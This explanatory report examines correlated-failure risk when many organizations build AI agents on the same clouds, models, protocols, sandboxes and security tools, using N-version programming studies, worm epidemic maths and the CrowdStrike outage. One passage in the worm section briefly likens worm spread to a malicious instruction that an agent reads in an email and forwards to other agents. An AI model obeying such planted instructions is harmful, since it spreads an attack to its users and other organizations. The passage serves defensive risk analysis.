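# Monoculture risk when many organizations run AI agents on one shared substrate

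## What AI agents run on and what a monoculture is

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as running code or sending payments. An agent's substrate is everything it needs to run: computing hardware and cloud, the model, a gateway and protocols, a sandbox, and security tools. Few organizations build much of this themselves. They rent or install it, often from the same suppliers as their competitors. A monoculture is a population of users who depend on the same component and therefore share its flaws. In a monoculture, one flaw can stop or corrupt the work of many organizations at once, including organizations that have never dealt with each other.

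Surveys of financial firms show how widely AI agents have spread. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of surveyed firms were adopting agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots. In the UK, the Bank of England surveyed firms with the Financial Conduct Authority for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the firms that responded, 80% had deployed agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Financial Times account of the results. Close supervision limits what a misled agent can do, but it doesn't keep the agent running when a supplier fails.

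### One invoice, layer by layer

A furniture maker might use an agent to reconcile its invoices. When a supplier emails a PDF invoice, the agent has to find the matching purchase order and delivery note, compare quantities and prices, enter the amount in the ledger, and pass anything odd to a clerk.

The agent program runs on a rented server. A cloud company supplies the machine, along with storage, power, cooling and a network connection, from a data center that serves many other customers. The furniture maker can usually choose the server's region, but not which other customers share the data center.

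The program then sends the text of the invoice, its standing instructions and a list of available tools to a model. The model returns the next step, such as a request to look up a purchase order. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the invoice is settled. If the model is commercial, its developer's servers usually run it for all customers, so the furniture maker's bank and insurer may be sending their documents to the same model. The furniture maker may not have chosen the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 prominent agents, describes Breeze, a product from the business software company HubSpot that selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. A company that buys Breeze depends on OpenAI even if it has never signed a contract with OpenAI.

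The program often reaches the model through a gateway, software that passes an organization's requests to one or more models and usually holds the access keys. Some gateways are hosted services with many customers, and others are packages that each organization installs for itself. To reach the ledger and the purchase orders, the agent also needs a tool protocol, an agreed format for asking other software to do something. The most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A protocol cannot go down, because it is not a running service, but everyone who follows it is exposed to the weaknesses in its design, and everyone who installs the same code library for it is exposed to that library's bugs.

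If the totals do not add up, the agent may write a short script to recompute them line by line. The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty or malicious code from reaching the rest of the company's files. The agent's vendor often supplies the sandbox. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access, so a weakness in that design could affect all of the product's users.

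Programs called analyzers check the whole process for danger by inspecting code, traffic or behavior. One scans the PDF for malware, another compares the script's libraries with a list of known vulnerabilities, and a sensor on the server looks for signs of an intrusion. Some analyzers are specific to AI. Breeze surrounds its model with Purple Llama, a set of safety tools that Meta publishes for anyone to use. Security sensors tend to need deep access to the machine and frequent updates, which is how one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike could crash millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

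The furniture maker may have a contract only with the agent's vendor but still depend on half a dozen other organizations. Staufer and colleagues call this a chain of dependencies, which runs from model providers through the platforms that coordinate agents to the businesses that deploy them. They conclude that no single party in the chain bears clear responsibility. The platform cannot foresee every use of its agents, while the business deploying them has no way to inspect the model.

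### Monoculture and its near relations

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole field sown with a single variety. In computing, the term makes sense only with respect to a particular component. The furniture maker shares its cloud with one group of organizations, its model with another, and the library that reads its PDF files with a third. A flaw in the library endangers only the organizations that use it.

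A single point of failure is one running service whose loss stops everyone who uses it. In January 2016, part of the Nipigon River Bridge in Ontario failed. The Trans-Canada Highway has no detour there, so the failure cut road traffic between eastern and western Canada. It affected drivers whatever make of car they had, because they all depended on the same bridge.

Two organizations can share a flaw without sharing any running system. Suppose the furniture maker and a hospital have each installed the same free PDF library on their own machines, but have no server, network or supplier in common. If the library mishandles a certain kind of malformed file, an attacker who emails that file to both can break into both, and neither will have any reason to connect its trouble with the other's. It is just as ordinary for organizations to share infrastructure but not software. If two companies rent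 servers in one data center and run entirely different software on them, a power failure there stops both. Restoring the power brings every tenant back, whereas each user of the PDF library has to find and replace its own copy.

When a developer hosts its own model, the service is a single point of failure because every customer's agent stops if the servers go down. The customers are also a monoculture because, if the model misreads a certain invoice layout, every customer's agent is liable to make the same mistake, even when the servers run perfectly. A backup data center helps with the outage but does not correct the misreading.

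Much of the literature uses "single point of failure" for shared flaws as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, discusses reliance on a few models under that heading, but it mostly describes a shared flaw, in which a fault in one model appears in every application that depends on it. Staufer and colleagues apply the term to price changes, service outages and safety regressions (a new version of a model that behaves less safely than the old one). Of these, only an outage is a single point of failure in the narrow sense. A regression is a shared flaw, and a price change is a matter of market power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, distinguishes single points of failure from correlation, in which independent deployments suffer from one outside trigger, and from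 systemic risk, in which losses arise from dealings between agents, such as one bank's agent with another's.

In a cascade, each failure causes the next. The Slammer worm spread this way in 2003, with each infected computer sending copies to others. In a common-cause failure, several units fail together because of one shared cause, as when a vendor sends a bad update to all its customers. Slammer had elements of both, since it could spread only between machines with the same flaw. But a cascade can also run through systems that differ from one another. For example, the furniture maker's agent might enter a wrong total, and the supplier's agent might act on it even though it runs on a different model and a different cloud.

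Market concentration is measured by sales. In Britain, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each receive between 30% and 40% of customers' spending on cloud services, according to findings by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition regulator, reported in BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe* (2025). The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the regulator consider giving both companies a special status under its digital markets powers. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to pursue investigations into that status for the time being, according to *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* by the law firm Macfarlanes (2026).

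Market share by spending is a poor guide to how many customers would fail together. AWS and Microsoft run separate data centers, so a customer of one may be unaffected by an outage at the other. A free software library has no sales, so it would have no market share even if half the world depended on it. Many competing companies can also depend on the same few suppliers. The 30 agents on the AI Agent Index's website come from 22 companies, but there is less variety in the models they use.

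The argument against software monocultures is much older than AI agents. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is its best-known statement. The seven security specialists wrote about Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate they cited made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Their proposal that governments help break the monoculture is still disputed, but their distinction between redundancy and diversity has lasted. Redundancy means having spare copies. It works well and cheaply against random faults, since another disk can take over when one burns out. It offers little protection against a flaw that all the copies contain, because whatever defeats one will defeat the rest. Protection against shared flaws takes diversity, meaning more than one kind of machine or operating system, much as a farmer plants more than one crop. Geer and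 colleagues called the danger "cascade failure" because they had worms in mind, but their reasoning holds for any shared flaw, whether or not it spreads by itself. The furniture maker would gain redundancy by adding a second server with the same PDF library, and a little diversity if that server used a different library.

### How concentrated each layer is

The best evidence on models comes from Staufer and colleagues, who examined the 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three developers, only Chinese companies ran their own proprietary models. Since five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, "almost all" probably means at most 25. Nine of the 30, mostly products for businesses, explicitly let users choose among model providers. Having this choice makes it easier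 to leave a failing provider, but it does not by itself change how many customers depend on each provider at a given moment.

These are counts of products, so a product with a hundred users counts as much as one with a hundred million. Staufer and colleagues also chose agents for their prominence, left out specialized and in-house ones, and worked from public documents. Their result describes the products on offer, but it does not measure what share of all agent work runs on each model.

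Official assessments do not fill that gap. Bengio and colleagues write that applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, but they give no shares of use. They add that separately developed models may share weaknesses, in which case counting suppliers would overstate diversity. The first edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already judged market shares highly concentrated and noted that little research existed on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

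In Garvey and colleagues' survey of financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many firms use several providers, and at least 33% must use both OpenAI and Google. This gives them some diversity, but how much depends on whether they can switch providers for the same task. A firm that can move its invoice agent from one provider to the other within minutes has a backup, while a firm that uses OpenAI for invoices and Google for customer letters depends on both and has no backup for either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* holds that most application developers keep backups ready with a second provider. The survey figures are consistent with that claim but do not establish it.

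Cloud figures are more plentiful, though they measure different things. Garvey and colleagues found that the three largest cloud providers serve more than 80% of financial firms, with AWS at 46%. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. By 2026, according to 凤凰网, three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The rise from 73% to 79% is weak evidence of a trend, because only about 100 firms completed the later survey in full and the two categories may not match. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience, describes the layer of suppliers beneath the model providers as even more concentrated, but surveys that ask firms about their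 own clouds do not cover that layer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls MCP near-universally adopted, but Staufer and colleagues found that only 20 of the 30 agents support it. Among the 13 agents for businesses, 12 do, so "near-universally" is fair for a company choosing an invoice agent. Six agents support the rival Agent-to-Agent protocol. An agent that supports a protocol may not use it, however, and vendors often promote their own connectors instead.

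The Index does not break down gateways, sandboxes or analyzers by product. It does report that nine of the 30 agents have public documents describing a sandbox or similar isolation. The other 21 may well have one too. The Index does not show how many of the nine rely on the same isolation software, and that number is needed to estimate how many agents a single escape route would affect.

These gaps exist partly because nobody is well placed to see the overlap. A company can, with effort, list its own suppliers, but not everyone else's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in open environments, where agents of many owners meet, no deployer can observe how far the others rely on the same models. Many firms also have limited knowledge of their own supply chain. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, as reported by 凤凰网, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems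 that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances of safety.

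## How sharing a component makes failures coincide

Suppose 1,000 organizations each run an AI agent, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given year. On average, 10 of them fail per year. That average is the sum of the individual chances, so it doesn't depend on what the organizations share. But sharing a component can make the number of failures in a particular year differ more from the average.

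Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, so an average of 10 fail per year. If they fail independently, the yearly number of failures has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 3. Most years bring between 4 and 16 failures, and a year with 100 is practically impossible. If all 1,000 instead depend on one component and fail only when it does, then no organization fails in 99 years out of 100, and all of them fail in the remaining year. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99. An organization that looks only at its own record cannot tell which case applies, because its own chance of failing is 1% in both.

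### Correlation and the effective number

Most real populations lie somewhere between these extremes, and the correlation ρ gives their position, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Take n organizations that each fail with probability p, with the same correlation ρ between any two of them. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

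The part before the bracket is the variance if the n organizations fail independently. The bracket adds the effect of correlation, which is proportional to ρ and to the n − 1 other organizations that each one can fail alongside. Among 1,000 organizations there are 499,500 pairs, so even a weak correlation within each pair adds substantially to the variance. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 10, three times the figure for independent organizations.

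If 1,000 organizations each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the yearly number of failures is about 32. At that correlation, once one organization has failed, the chance that any other given organization fails in the same year is about 11% instead of 1%. The effective number, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), is the number of independent organizations whose failure rate would vary as much from year to year. Here it is about 10.

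Adding more organizations hardly helps to average out bad luck. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred organizations count as 9.2 independent ones, and 10,000 count as 9.99. The figure never rises above 1/ρ, which here is 10, so the first hundred organizations provide almost all of the averaging.

The formula gives the standard deviation of the number of failures but not the full distribution. Two populations can have the same average and the same ρ, and therefore the same standard deviation, but call for different preparations. In one, no organization fails in most years, but about one year in eleven brings roughly 109 failures. In the other, about 9 organizations fail in an ordinary year, and about once in a thousand years all 1,000 fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, made a similar complaint about software models that described dependence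 with one correlation coefficient, which doesn't show how the chance of a joint failure varies with the input.

### Splitting the customers among ten suppliers

Suppose the 1,000 organizations now divide equally among ten suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one supplier fails that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Each failure stops 100 organizations instead of 1,000.

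| Arrangement | Average failures per year | Standard deviation | Chance of any failure in a year | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 3 | almost 100% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Ten suppliers | 10 | 31 | 9.6% | 9.6% | practically 0 |
| One component | 10 | 99 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The ten-supplier case has an effective number of exactly ten. Each organization shares a supplier with 99 of the other 999, so the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.1, the same as before. Two or more suppliers fail in about 0.4% of years.

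Diversity of this kind makes large failures smaller and more common without changing the average number of organizations affected. Whether this helps depends on how harm grows with the number of organizations that fail together. If repair crews can restore 100 organizations a week and one of ten suppliers fails, all its customers are working again within a week. If every organization fails at once, some wait ten weeks. When help is scarce or customers need somewhere else to go, a failure ten times as large does more than ten times the damage, so splitting organizations among suppliers is worthwhile. Splitting has no benefit if each organization suffers the same harm however many others are down. An individual organization faces a 1% chance of failure either way, so it has little reason to pay extra to belong to a more varied population.

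The comparison assumes that ten smaller suppliers would each be as reliable as one large supplier. If they are less reliable, the average number of failures goes up. The comparison also assumes that the suppliers fail independently, which they don't if they all rent from the same data center. Even suppliers with no component in common can fail together, as engineers learned about software in the 1980s.

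### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. All the versions run at once, and a voter picks the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts wear out at different times. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls already relied on comparing the outputs of two separately written programs.

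Eckhardt and Lee, both at NASA, showed why this multiplication is usually wrong, even if the teams never exchange a word. Their model starts with all the programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero. For a program that reads invoices, a credit note with negative totals might have a much higher one. If two programs are drawn at random from this population, the chance that both fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that turn up in use, the chance of a joint failure is

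(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would get if failures on a random input were independent. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So although the programs fail independently on any one known input, their failures on a random input are dependent, because one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Each therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26.

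The gap is small here because the two conditions differ little. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example closer to real software, in which 99% of demands are easy for everyone and the remaining 1% vary from fairly easy to very hard. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of demands, but they fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time.

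In this model, the correlation ρ between two such programs is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average of θ. ρ is about 0.04 for the coins and 0.64 for Littlewood and colleagues' programs. Programs that almost never fail can therefore still be highly correlated if their rare failures all fall on the same few inputs.

With no data on how θ varies in practice, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible pattern in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 uses. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but their model required seventeen. On an input that more than half of the population of versions gets wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

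Two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs made by two different methods, each with its own θ. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In the coin example, if the second coin had the two probabilities reversed, two tails would come up with probability 0.24, less than the 0.25 for independent coins. For someone choosing a backup, whether it does well where the main system does badly therefore matters more than whether it comes from a different vendor.

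Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same algebra to a pair of AI systems, one of which writes code while the other checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their separate failure rates plus the covariance of those failures. Auditing standards try to secure independence by requiring that the checker belong to a different organization. Two organizations that license the same model can satisfy that rule and still miss the same flaws. Ghanem proposes testing independence directly by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently. Equal rates would show independence. Ghanem presents the larger claim, that AI systems from one source fail together across building, defending and attacking software, as an untested hypothesis.

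### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of independence, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar reflections, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students knew they had to work independently, and their instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other.

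Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a separately written reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. The observed number was 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain it. At least three programs failed on 704 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

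A shared university does not explain the overlap either, because one program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs. Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings that any programmer might have. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

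Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one task and to programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written by students, though some of the students had worked professionally. It showed that calculations based on independence could be far too optimistic, but Knight and Leveson said explicitly that it did not show N-version programming to be useless.

#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that a casual classroom exercise was not N-version programming, which they said required strict rules for isolating the teams, thorough testing and a larger problem. Their own study used six programs written in six languages. They had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

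In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no count of coincident failures, so its results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ than their own short specification did. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part, had also rejected independence, using methods close to those the critics recommended.

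Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether failures are independent, since their critics had never tested this. The critics' weaker claim, that careful methods reduce coincident failures, is better supported. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cai and colleagues in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures sharply reduced such failures.

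Whether the remaining overlap is tolerable depends on what the system is for. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. A majority vote of three failed on about 40 on average, but would have failed on only about 1 if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues point out that these are averages, and that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average is therefore of little use to someone who has to certify one particular trio. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence for systems whose permitted failure rate is extremely low.

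#### Repeating it with AI agents

Forty years later, AI coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent program, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in programs from rival vendors' agents.

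Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed. Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for the method. The averages somewhat overstate its benefit, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures and any two sound programs could outvote it. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a trio but not those shared by at least two.

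*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same partial benefit in a broader test of programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, but less than 30% when one model wrote them all. Using several models therefore helps, though models from different developers also tend to make the same errors. Almeida and colleagues likewise found that pairs of AI-written programs could be more reliable than single ones, by an amount that varied with the task and the programming language.

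### Attacks that spread from machine to machine

Every failure described so far has come from a shared supplier or a shared difficulty. A worm also spreads between machines, because each machine it infects attacks others. If an infected machine contacts c others before someone cleans it up, and a share v of all machines has the flaw the worm exploits, then each infected machine infects c × v more. When this product is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out, but when it is above 1, the outbreak can grow.

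With 5 contacts per infected machine, the critical share is 20%. If 10% of machines are vulnerable, each infection causes half a new one on average, and an outbreak that starts with one machine typically ends after about two. If 30% are vulnerable, each infection causes 1.5 new ones, and the twentieth generation would include more than 3,000 machines if growth didn't slow as the worm ran out of targets. An outbreak that takes hold eventually reaches about 58% of the vulnerable machines if contacts are random, or 17% of all machines. If 60% are vulnerable, it reaches 94% of them, or 56% of all machines. Doubling the vulnerable share therefore more than triples the number of infected machines, whereas in the supplier example, doubling the number of customers only doubled the number of failures when the supplier went down.

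The number of contacts matters as much as the vulnerable share. A worm that tries 10,000 random addresses before anyone stops it needs only one vulnerable machine in 10,000 to keep growing. No realistic amount of diversity can prevent an outbreak of such a worm, though diversity still protects machines without the flaw. Diversity can stop an attack only when contacts are few or defenders are quick. The same calculation would apply to a malicious instruction that one AI agent reads in an email and forwards to others. The messages would be the contacts, and v would be the share of agents that obey the instruction.

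The figure of about 40% that people sometimes quote as a general danger level comes from Daniel Geer, the first author of *CyberInsecurity*. In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security* (2007), he wrote that simulations at George Mason University showed the risk of general collapse rises sharply when about 40% of computers are alike. He described this as an upper bound on tolerable monoculture, citing a 2004 working paper by Sean Gorman and three colleagues.

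*A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, a second paper by the same four researchers (Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues), describes such a simulation. They built a network of 12,000 machines in which, as on the internet, a few machines had very many links and most had few. They randomly assigned 1% of the machines to a new type, released an attack that affected only that type, and counted how many machines were cut off from the network. They repeated this with 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%. The number of disconnected machines rose steadily until the vulnerable type made up 43% of the network, then jumped almost vertically as large parts of the network lost contact with each other.

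The 43% depends heavily on where the vulnerable machines are. When Gorman and colleagues gave the flaw to the best-connected machines first, the turning point came at around 17%. They called this arrangement unrealistic, but it shows that a product with a modest market share can be dangerous if it runs on the best-connected machines. The strength of the attack matters too. *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology* (2015), a review of biological ideas in computer security, describes a later study in which outbreaks were considerably smaller when the attacker needed more effort to find targets, which amounts to lowering c.

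Gorman and colleagues warned against treating their results as hard numbers, since a different network, attack or flaw could give very different ones. Geer's upper bound goes well beyond what that warning allows. The simulation also measured a particular kind of harm, in which machines without the flaw lose their connection because the machines around them have failed. That is a reasonable model of routers, which pass on other people's traffic, but it fits AI agents less well, because a furniture maker's broken invoice agent doesn't usually cut anyone else off from the network. The simulation is good evidence that damage can jump suddenly as a monoculture grows, but it gives no reason to think that a model or a sandbox used by 39% of organizations is safe.

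## What the CrowdStrike outage and Log4Shell showed

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put this at less than 1% of all Windows machines, far below the 43% at which Gorman and colleagues' simulated network broke apart. Even so, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals cancelled surgery. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in a free software library that thousands of products contained. The flaw crashed nothing by itself, and four years later developers were still downloading millions of vulnerable copies of the library.

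### How the update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a sensor on each of a customer's computers. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls memory, files and every other program. This lets the sensor detect each program as it starts and block a malicious one in time. But if a kernel driver reads memory it isn't allowed to read, Windows stops the whole machine, whereas it would close only the program if an ordinary program did the same.

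CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of its code and, between versions, by sending out "Rapid Response Content", which is data describing suspicious behavior for the existing code to look for. Attackers change their methods constantly, so these updates go out 10 to 12 times a day, according to a CrowdStrike executive's congressional testimony reported in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

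CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February 2024 with a new version of the sensor. That version included a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The file defining the template listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Content written for the template could set each field to either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything. As long as the 21st field held a wildcard, the sensor never looked up the missing value.

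Several checks could have caught the mismatch. When engineers built the sensor, no tool compared the two numbers. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test on March 5 used content designed to match any value. CrowdStrike then released four pieces of content for the template in March and April, again with wildcards, and all worked.

On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked them against the definitions file, which wrongly listed 21 inputs, and passed both. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st input from a list of 20. It didn't check whether it was reading past the end of the list and couldn't handle the resulting fault, so Windows crashed.

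CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on the March tests, the validator and the earlier successful releases. Together these were much weaker evidence than they looked, because none of them covered a specific pattern in the last field. The validator also used the same definitions file as the tool engineers wrote the content with, so it could not detect an error in that file. Ghanem's warning about AI systems that check each other's code applies here too, because a checker adds little protection if it shares the builder's mistake.

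### Why it spread in minutes and took days to repair

CrowdStrike released sensor code more cautiously than the data in its content updates. It tried new sensor versions on its own machines, then on those of early adopters, before releasing them generally. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of these precautions covered content updates, which went to all customers at once. A hospital that kept its sensors one version behind could therefore receive the faulty content at the same time as everyone else.

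The update went live at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Each minute, it reached an average of about 109,000 machines that crashed as a result. Only Windows machines that were online during that time and ran a sensor version from February or later were at risk. It was just after midnight in New York when the update went live, so many office laptops there were probably off, while servers and hospital workstations were more likely to be running.

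Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but the others already had the faulty file on disk. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early, so a restarted machine could crash again before it could download a fix. GeekWire reported that the machine had to be started in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and the file deleted. Someone had to do this at every computer unless the organization's IT staff could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair took ten minutes, repairing all 8.5 million affected machines would take about 1.4 million hours, or a year's work for some 700 people.

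By the evening of July 29, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete. But the 99% figure includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service may have been lower.

### How less than 1% of machines could ground airlines

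The 1% is a share of all Windows machines, including home computers, which rarely run CrowdStrike's sensor. CrowdStrike's customers are mostly organizations, and Microsoft attributed the outage's broad impact to the many critical services they run. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated that the outage hit a quarter of the Fortune 500, including about three quarters of its health and banking companies and all six of its airlines.

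The crashes also clustered within organizations. An airport desk with three check-in computers can normally lose one and keep working, but if all three run the same sensor, one bad update can stop them all.

United Airlines cancelled flights and could not process payments at airports for several days. It was fully back online by the morning of July 22, according to a court complaint by one of its insurers, described in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026). The Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham cancelled all scheduled nonurgent surgeries, procedures and visits, and a doctor who could not open electronic records went back to writing everything on paper (Advisory Board, 2024). A later study in JAMA Network Open estimated that the outage interrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were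 ones that patients used directly or that related to their care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*.

Running a different operating system protected companies from the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) notes that more than half of Fortune 500 companies used CrowdStrike. Fewer than half of those users suffered disruption. Software and IT companies, which mostly run Linux on their cloud servers, were among the least affected. They may also have recovered better, but CrowdStrike confirmed that the update did not affect Linux or Mac machines. The dangerous monoculture was the combination of CrowdStrike's sensor and Windows, so a company could avoid the risk by replacing either one.

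#### What it cost

Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Health companies lost about $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and the six airlines $860 million. Manufacturers, with 18 times the airlines' revenue, lost $36 million. The outage cost airlines more than 400 times as much per dollar of revenue as it cost manufacturers.

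Parametrix modeled these figures and published them five days after the outage, when many machines were still down. They leave out smaller companies, organizations outside the United States, and losses that spread from one company to another. The worldwide total was probably higher, but Parametrix did not estimate it. Parametrix also sells insurance against this kind of event, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the losses.

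Insurers covered only a small part of the losses. Parametrix expected them to pay 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. The risk modeling company CyberCube put insured losses across the cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Gorelick (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. Large companies often agree to cover the first part of any loss themselves. United's policy started to pay only after the airline had absorbed $50 million, according to Romero. In July 2026 United was still in court with one insurer over a $5 million share of its claim. United says every other insurer in the program paid its share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

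### What CrowdStrike changed

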